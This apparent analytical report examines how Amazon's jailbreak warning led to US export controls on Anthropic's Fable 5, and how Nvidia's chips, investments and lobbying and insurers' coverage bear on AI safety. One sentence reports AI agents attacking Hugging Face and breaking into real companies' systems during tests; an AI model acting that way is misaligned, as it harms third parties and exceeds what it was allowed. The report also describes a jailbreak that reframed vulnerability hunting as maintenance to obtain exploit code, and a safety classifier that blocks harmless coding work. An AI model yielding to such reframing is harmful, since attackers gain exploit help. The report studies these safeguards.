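The two sides disagree about the hours before the ultimatum. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday and tried to get it to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said the government had not mentioned a national security threat before the 1 p.m. call and gave no details of one then. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

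Anthropic did not comply with the ultimatum, as the models stayed up until the evening, after the 2:30 p.m. deadline. It is less clear whether officials had given it enough information to justify a shutdown. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

### Why a rule about foreigners removed the model for everyone

The directive required Anthropic to obtain a government licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States. As the law firm Steptoe explained, American law treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

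The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Any conversation with an unverified user could have breached the order and led to penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave this as the reason for disabling both models for all customers.

The directive did not literally order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no system for checking its users' nationality on the evening of 12 June. With more time, Anthropic might have kept the model available to American organisations that could vouch for their staff, and Mythos 5 did return to approved organisations first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now needed ways to check the nationality of AI users.

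The shutdown also cut off organisations that Glasswing was meant to help, including the South Korean government and Korean companies in the programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

The government had chosen an unusual tool. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI models that people use over the internet. The controls lasted 18 days, until Anthropic negotiated their removal.

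### How serious the bypass was

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software that contained security flaws. The model refused when asked directly to look for them, but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. It found several flaws and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them.

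Anthropic thought this was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same material to weaker models, and that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If these tests were sound, the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that other models couldn't provide.

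Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, to read the report. She serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and helped create the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders who find flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had asked for help finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair, which defenders need every day and which she did not regard as a bypass.

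Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their support is good evidence that defenders valued Fable 5. It is much weaker evidence about the bypass, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the report.

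The comparison with weaker models is also limited. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so the test can't show whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that no other model could find. Anthropic's first statement mentioned the discovery of flaws but not the demonstration of an attack. Anthropic later listed the automatic writing of such attacks among the things Fable 5's safeguards should stop, so the bypass produced at least one result of a type that Anthropic wanted to block, even though weaker models could match it.

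The administration objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the episode. Sacks accused the company of putting continued sales of a consumer product before safety. According to Steptoe, some Democrats, including Senator Mark Kelly, shared the concern about the models, and Kelly said he agreed with the administration.

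The criticism has some merit even if the bypass was minor. Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was dangerous, and it could have offered to pause Fable 5 for a few days while its engineers investigated. But officials gave it 90 minutes to recall a major product over a type of weakness found in every leading model. They also reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

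The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department imposed the controls. But CAISI has apparently published nothing about these tests, and Anthropic, which made the claim on the day it announced the model's return, had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable result.

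An independent test in July also favoured Fable 5. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but that those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with new safeguards, so they don't show how well the June version was protected. But they suggest that the government had restricted one of the better protected models. An official told Axios that the government did not restrict the others because none of them was as capable as Mythos.

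On the published evidence, the bypass was a real but small failure. That assessment would change if Amazon's report turned out to contain a result that weaker models could not reproduce.

### What Anthropic changed

By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had made or promised several changes:

- A new classifier: This is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. By Anthropic's account, the new version stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases.
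- More false alarms: The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 users get a notice when this happens, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.
- Earlier government access: When a new model is a significant advance in an area that matters to national security, selected agencies will get expanded access before release. They can test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's engineers.
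- Faster warnings: Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- Joint research: Anthropic will provide dedicated teams and computing power for government work on AI security.
- A way to report jailbreaks: Outside researchers can submit them through the platform HackerOne, and a new team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

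The false alarms occur because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This safety margin was already much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and users had complained about it. Closing the gap that Amazon found meant blocking even more legitimate work.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it could not be fixed, at least for the particular technique, but right that a fix would hurt defenders. In July she published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

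The controls led directly to the new classifier, but they explain less of Anthropic's cooperation with government. Anthropic had already worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

Other developers may also have become more careful. One person familiar with the directive told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to defy the White House. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggested that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because the episode had alarmed it. That is plausible, but the timing is almost the only evidence for it.

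### The jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic argued that the June dispute had been so hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company published a draft scale in early July. Anthropic was developing this standard for future disputes with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose report had started the June dispute.

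The draft scores a jailbreak on four factors: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easy the technique is to find. The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

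The capability a jailbreak adds matters most in the scoring. If it gives an attacker nothing new, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today would give them nothing new because every security scanner can do the same.

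The bypass in Amazon's report would probably rate CJS-0 under this rule, based on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so such a rating would not be an independent judgement on who was right. The rule is still sensible, since blocking a task in one model achieves little when people can do it with another. Its weakness is that applying it requires knowing what the jailbroken model could do at its worst, which the two sides disagreed about in June.

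Anthropic's draft has not become a standard under its own name. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a similar framework, as Kumari, in *Explained*, described. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the two documents strikingly alike but could not confirm that Anthropic had contributed to the Forum's. The Forum gives each of the four questions a score from 0 to 3:

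| Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Existing tools or models can already do the same | The attacker gets roughly what a model without safeguards could do |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer every attempt | A novice can use it to run an automated attack |
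| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Neither version binds a government, so even after the Forum finishes its work, the Commerce Department could respond to a low-scoring jailbreak as it did in June.

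### Whether Amazon was decisive

The administration and Anthropic both linked the directive to Amazon's report, though they disagreed about almost everything else. An official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Sacks said the warning came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic wrote that the directive came after the government learned of the report by Amazon's researchers. The timing also fits, since officials took no action against Fable 5 from Tuesday to Thursday, then restricted it the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

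According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. If the others had found separate bypasses, officials might have acted without hearing from Amazon. But the public accounts do not name these companies or describe what they told the government. Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak, so some callers may have been repeating Amazon's news or adding general worries.

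*The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, had wanted emergency export controls before the launch of Fable 5. The scope of the directive supports this, because it also restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had intentionally released with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners. Concern about who those partners were is a much better reason for that restriction than a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. But the agency had not persuaded the administration in the weeks before Jassy's call, so its pressure alone doesn't explain why the controls came on 12 June.

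Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*. The newspaper's account, which relies on unnamed officials, makes Amazon's warning look less important. Bezos's ownership is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it doesn't make the account false. The fact that the directive covered Mythos 5 provides some confirmation.

The evidence about China is weaker. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Nobody has publicly identified the group or explained how it might have got access. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Officials may have kept quiet to protect intelligence, or the suspicion may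 have been a version of the earlier worry about the Korean company.

Hostility towards Anthropic may have made the response harsher. Kahn reported an unnamed source's claim that the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", had inflamed the dispute. Sacks denied that the earlier fight over military contracts had played any part. However, the hostility was months old, so, like the agency's pressure, it explains why the response was severe better than it explains the timing.

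A source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its view, Nolan reported. If officials had commissioned the test, they would have received the result whether or not Jassy mentioned it, and Amazon would have been more of an adviser than an initiator. But two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the subject himself. The accounts may describe different moments, because White House officials did ask him to repeat his warning to Bessent. All of these sources were close to Amazon, which had good reason to avoid looking like an informer against a company it partly owns.

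The most likely explanation is that Amazon's report determined when the government acted, while the quarrel over Glasswing and the agency's earlier push made officials ready to use such a drastic measure. Anthropic's response mattered too, since officials claimed that a fix or a pause would have satisfied them. Without Amazon's warning, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online that weekend, but the administration might still have restricted Mythos 5 later, or acted against both models after another company's warning.

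### What Amazon intended

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before Jassy mentioned it to the White House. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models. These accounts suggest a general warning more than an attempt to get one product withdrawn, but they come from people familiar with Amazon. The company said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

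Frooman's model of stakeholder influence supports the same conclusion. It predicts that Amazon would press for changes by setting its own conditions, because Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. Amazon could have declined to sell Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed the gap, but there is no sign that it tried. Going to the government was a clumsy way to improve a safeguard, because Amazon lost a product and could not control what officials did next.

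Amazon could have foreseen some of the consequences. Jassy must have known how badly Anthropic and the administration were getting on, and Amazon had also planned a large investment in OpenAI, which stood to gain customers if Fable 5 was withdrawn. But there is no documentary or witness evidence that he wanted a shutdown. Afterwards Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined its work on the severity scale.

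### Case record

- **Decision:** Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers on 12 June 2026. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a stricter classifier.
- **What the actor wanted:** Unclear. Amazon apparently wanted officials to know about the bypass and about the hacking abilities of leading models in general. The shutdown was probably an unintended effect.
- **Lever:** Information from its own tests, together with access to senior officials. The government supplied the legal force.
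- **Direction:** No clear net effect on safety. Attackers and defenders both lost the models for nearly three weeks, and the new classifier closed a small gap but blocks more legitimate work.
- **Likely outcome without it:** Fable 5 would probably have stayed online on 12 June. The government might still have restricted the Mythos models later.
- **Strength of evidence:** Moderate that Amazon was decisive. Both sides link the directive to its report, but other companies called at the same time and parts of the government already wanted controls. Weak that Amazon intended the withdrawal.

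## Nvidia and the supply of chips

Nvidia's influence on developers is more diffuse than the single warning through which Amazon influenced Anthropic in June 2026. Nvidia designs graphics processors (GPUs), which many developers use to train and run their models. It has more than half of the market for GPUs in AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). A shortage of these chips can delay a release without anyone intending it. Nvidia can also use its chips and money to bargain with developers, and it lobbies governments over who may buy chips and how fast AI should advance.

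### How a shortage delays a release

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had wanted to release it to the $20 Plus subscribers at the same time but was "out of GPUs". He expected tens of thousands more GPUs the following week. Plus subscribers began to get the model on 5 March.

OpenAI let any paying software developer use GPT-4.5 through its programming interface from the first day, so safety can't explain the delay. It charged developers $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, which also suggests that GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. But a week of exclusive access made the Pro plan more attractive, so the shortage may not have been the only reason for the delay.

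Computing power was still scarce in 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* concludes that the shortage limited how much customers could use Claude, even as Anthropic's first-half revenue rose to $16.3 billion, 14 times that of the same period in 2025. This was a limit on use, not a delay to a particular model. Anthropic could buy extra capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

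A shortage of this kind is partly the developer's own choice, because a developer that tells customers it has no spare chips may be using many thousands of them to develop its next model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in those six months. Of that, $2.4 billion went on serving customers, and at least 66 percent went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

A chip shortage doesn't necessarily make a release safer, either. If it delays the release, testers get more time only if the developer uses the delay for testing. The classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers also need computing power, so a developer short of chips could be tempted to run fewer checks.

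### Telling a capacity limit from a safety limit

Developers sometimes have both reasons for restricting a model, and safety is the more flattering one to announce. The form of the restriction usually gives some indication of which reason matters:

| | Capacity limit | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gets access first** | Customers who pay more or joined the queue earlier | People whose identity or work the developer has checked |
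| **What the developer restricts** | The number of requests, whatever they are about | Particular kinds of request |
| **What ends the restriction** | More chips, a higher price or a cheaper way to run the model | A better safeguard or a reassuring test |

GPT-4.5 fits the middle column, and the June 2026 split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fits the right-hand column. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 presumably needed about the same computing power for each answer, so a chip shortage would not explain why Anthropic limited one of them to selected organisations.

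When a developer cites both safety and a shortage of computing capacity for delaying wider access to a model, the best evidence of whether each reason mattered comes after one of the two problems is resolved. If the model stays restricted after new chips arrive, capacity was not the only obstacle, and if customers still have to wait after the model passes its safety tests, neither was safety. Until then, either reason alone may be enough to explain the delay.

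### What Nvidia's investments require

Nvidia has invested large sums in the developers that use its chips. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion in the same deal. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud and to work with Nvidia on future chips and on engineering Anthropic's models.

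A year later Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at their public offering price. Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy a similar amount, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia and Alphabet Just Agreed to Buy $10 Billion Each* (2026). The New York Times' *Anthropic's Giant IPO Will Tie It Closer to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitment was the largest of the new ones.

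Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI earlier in 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Took a $30 Billion Investment From Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion connected with a data centre for OpenAI in Ohio, which Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang's exit?* lists among $118 billion of guarantees. If the party Nvidia has backed can't pay, Nvidia has to. The Ohio guarantee is nearly as large as Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October.

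The published accounts of these deals include sums, share prices and plans for joint engineering, but no safety conditions. Nvidia described its arrangement with Anthropic as "an investment and deep technology partnership". The contracts may contain terms the companies have kept private.

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, promised financial caution in November, saying the company would examine future investments and guarantees "rigorously" as the market matured. Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones en empresas* (2026) reports that Nvidia intends to keep supporting financially strong customers.

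These investments give Nvidia a reason to oppose a long pause. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in developers might fall in value, and it might have to pay on a guarantee. There is no public evidence that it has supplied or refused to supply anyone because of how they handled safety.

### Whether Google's and Amazon's chips are an alternative

Google designs chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Anthropic uses both, as well as GPUs from Nvidia and its rival AMD. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in Anthropic's prospectus and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion between 2026 and 2036. Sorted by type of chip, they come to:

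| Chips | Anthropic gets them through | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Google, Broadcom and other providers | $401–426 billion | 51–53% |
| Amazon's, including Trainium | Amazon | At least $110 billion | About 14% |
| Nvidia's GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda | About $251 billion | 31–32% |
| AMD's GPUs | AMD | More than $20 billion | About 2.5% |

The shares are rough because the sums mix minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. The shares also measure money, not computing power, and Amazon may supply some capacity on other firms' chips. But they suggest that Anthropic expects to get most of its future computing power from chips other than Nvidia's. Anthropic can also leave its largest Nvidia-based deal, with SpaceXAI, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. It must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums even if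 it doesn't use the capacity.

Anthropic still can't change supplier quickly, since it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Relying less on Nvidia also makes it more dependent on Google and Amazon. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic warned investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Google in particular would have a conflict of interest in enforcing safety rules against Anthropic, because it could use them to slow down a rival.

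OpenAI appears to rely more heavily on Nvidia, though no comparable breakdown of its chips is public.

### Export limits and the tracking of chips

Nvidia's lobbying has mostly concerned sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025. He told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. But he also argued that the restrictions had not slowed China and that Nvidia should offer Chinese buyers competitive chips because they would not accept degraded ones (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025).

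One bill before Congress at the time, the Gain AI Act, would have let American buyers claim AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Bloomberg called this a win for Nvidia. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

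The bill could have helped American developers get chips sooner, and so affected when they released their models. The effect would probably have been small at first, because Nvidia was selling few advanced chips in China at the time.

Nvidia lost much of its political support in November 2026. Huang resigned after admitting to a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. He returned 11 days later, with Trump's help. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the next defence bill, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, learned from unnamed sources:

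- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese firms' use of such chips in data centres abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking the buyer's inventory.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries.

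Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. In November the Trump administration had not endorsed the measures but was giving lawmakers suggestions on them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act could matter for safety as well as for exports, because anyone who wants to limit what developers do with large numbers of chips first has to know where the chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip answers with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. The signal has a top speed, *v*, so the time of the round trip, *t*, sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, *d*:

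*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur secretly shipped a chip to Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 37 milliseconds for its reply, and the buyer could lengthen that delay but not shorten it.

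Nvidia used to resist this sort of requirement. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and an industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A House committee nevertheless approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* described that version as a light one that did not force companies to build in tracking technology, but the committee release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* listed location checks among the bill's requirements.

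On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions in Congress, Nvidia changed course and announced that neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets Nvidia verify where chips are for American government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, so the earlier claim that tracking might be infeasible looks weak.

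KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Huang told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". The threat of legislation explains the timing better than a sudden change of mind does.

### Huang's rejection of a slowdown

When leading developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, Huang told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He also put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero and called the fears "made up".

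Huang rejected a slowdown in AI, saying that Nvidia would never ship a product that was unsafe or not ready, and that nobody was asking it to. He thought existing laws could deal with AI, and that people expected the industry to succeed and make America more prosperous. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reported these remarks alongside those of Dario Amodei, who wanted to give safety research and oversight time to catch up with the models.

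Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that companies were moving too fast towards self-improving AI and that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a "0% chance"*.

The main weakness in Huang's argument is that it concerns finished products, while Amodei and Coxon were also worried about what happens before release. A promise to release only safe products would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test, or Google's Gemini from breaking into the systems of three real companies during another.

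A probability of exactly zero is also very hard to defend for something so poorly understood. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement too, but justifying it would require much less evidence than ruling the danger out, as Huang does. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, since Huang's covers only the period up to 2030.

Others besides Huang had a commercial interest in the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* noted that developers of closed models might gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. A few weeks earlier, Huang had been more open to caution, saying that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

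No developer is publicly known to have moved faster because of what Huang said. Trump, his ally, also opposed a slowdown, but nothing public shows that Huang persuaded him.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The site hosts more than three million models. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. A year earlier, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia and called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI.

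The site's owner could refuse to host a dangerous model, much as Apple can refuse an app. This would make the model harder to find, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded, and the developer could publish it elsewhere.

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models "from every model builder" and will not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. He argues that open models improve safety because more people can examine and adapt them. Open models are also good for Nvidia's business, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

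Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet. The companies expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), and regulators may still object. The deal is not known to have changed any rule about which models developers may release on Hugging Face's site.

### Whether a chip supplier could enforce safety conditions

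Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that companies providing compute make outside supervision a condition of supply. Chip suppliers look well placed to do this, because a developer that orders its capacity more than a year ahead can't replace a missing delivery in time for its next training run. A condition in Nvidia's sales contracts would also reach developers through many cloud companies at once.

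Nvidia already sets conditions that affect more than its direct customers. Besides requiring Fleet Intelligence, it reportedly told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) cautions that Nvidia has not confirmed this and that its staff reportedly gave the instruction only orally. If the report is accurate, Nvidia already restricts whom cloud companies serve, and a safety condition could work similarly.

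Nvidia would need outside auditors to establish whether a developer had tested a model or kept a training run below an agreed size, because location software shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. TechRadar found that Nvidia had not announced any penalty even for neoclouds that fail to use its location software.

Competition law is another obstacle. In 2024 the US Department of Justice began investigating whether Nvidia had pressed cloud companies to buy several of its products together. France and China have also investigated Nvidia. If Nvidia withheld chips from one developer on safety grounds while owning shares in that developer's rivals, the developer could accuse it of abusing its position. An agreement among all the chip suppliers to refuse a developer would leave it with no other supplier, but would look even more like an illegal boycott. A legal requirement from the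 government would largely remove this problem.

Nvidia also has little commercial reason to set safety conditions voluntarily. A condition strict enough to stop a training run would reduce its sales and could damage the companies it has invested in. Anthropic could respond by moving more work to Google's and Amazon's chips, though OpenAI might find this harder.

Commercial interest is probably the strongest of these objections, because it makes Nvidia unlikely to try imposing a condition, while the others affect how well one would work. Nvidia's reversal on tracking suggests that it would enforce a safety rule if a government demanded one. It opposed conditions on exports for as long as it could, then accepted them when Congress was about to impose them.

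### Case records

**The staggered release of GPT-4.5**

- **Decision:** OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers on 27 February 2025 and to Plus subscribers from 5 March.
- **What the actor wanted:** Nvidia wanted to sell chips. The delay was an unintended effect of a shortage.
- **Lever:** The supply of GPUs.
- **Direction:** No clear effect on safety. Software developers could already use the model.
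- **Likely outcome without it:** Both groups of subscribers would probably have received the model on the same day.
- **Strength of evidence:** Moderate that a shortage caused the delay, because Altman is the only source for it and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favour Pro subscribers. Weak that any choice by Nvidia caused the shortage, since OpenAI's own rapid growth could explain it.

**Nvidia's investments and its opposition to a slowdown**

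- **Decision:** No safety-relevant decision by a developer has a public link to Nvidia's investments, its lobbying or Huang's statements.
- **What the actor wanted:** Continued growth in AI, few limits on whom it could sell to, and no slowdown.
- **Lever:** Money, guarantees, the supply of chips and access to politicians.
- **Direction:** Towards greater risk if it discouraged developers from pausing. Nvidia's lobbying may also have delayed tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.
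- **Likely outcome without it:** Developers would probably have made much the same decisions about releases and safeguards, though they would have had less money to build with.
- **Strength of evidence:** Weak. Nvidia's interests and public statements point in the same direction, but no document or witness connects them to a developer's decision.

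## Insurers, business buyers and the exclusion of AI risks

An insurer loses money when a developer it covers causes an accident, so it has a stronger commercial reason than Nvidia to ask for safeguards. Businesses that build products on an AI model can also lose money when the model misbehaves. But insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by limiting what they cover. No insurer or business customer is publicly known to have changed a frontier model's release by demanding more safety.

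### How insurance can make a developer more or less careful

An insurer can refuse cover or charge a careless company more for it. It can also make precautions a condition of the policy, reject a claim if the company neglected them, and inspect the company before and during the policy. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, applicants for cyber insurance already fill in a lengthy questionnaire about their safeguards, and those with better safeguards pay lower premiums.

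Insurers do this to make money. The Institute for Law & AI explains that lower risks let an insurer cut premiums and win customers. It adds that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every accident the customer avoids. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. This problem is called moral hazard, and the premium can correct it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that leads to $500 million in claims. A filter that costs $3 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The insurer charges the average cost of claims plus 20 percent.

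| | Yearly cost without the filter | Yearly cost with the filter | Result of buying the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $5 million + $3 million = $8 million | Saves $2 million |
| Full insurance, fixed premium | $12 million | $12 million + $3 million = $15 million | Costs $3 million |
| Full insurance, premium based on the risk | $12 million | $6 million + $3 million = $9 million | Saves $3 million |

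In all three rows, the filter costs less than the harm it prevents. But if the premium is fixed, the developer pays for the filter and the insurer gets all the savings. Basing the premium on the risk solves this only if the insurer can find out whether the filter exists and works.

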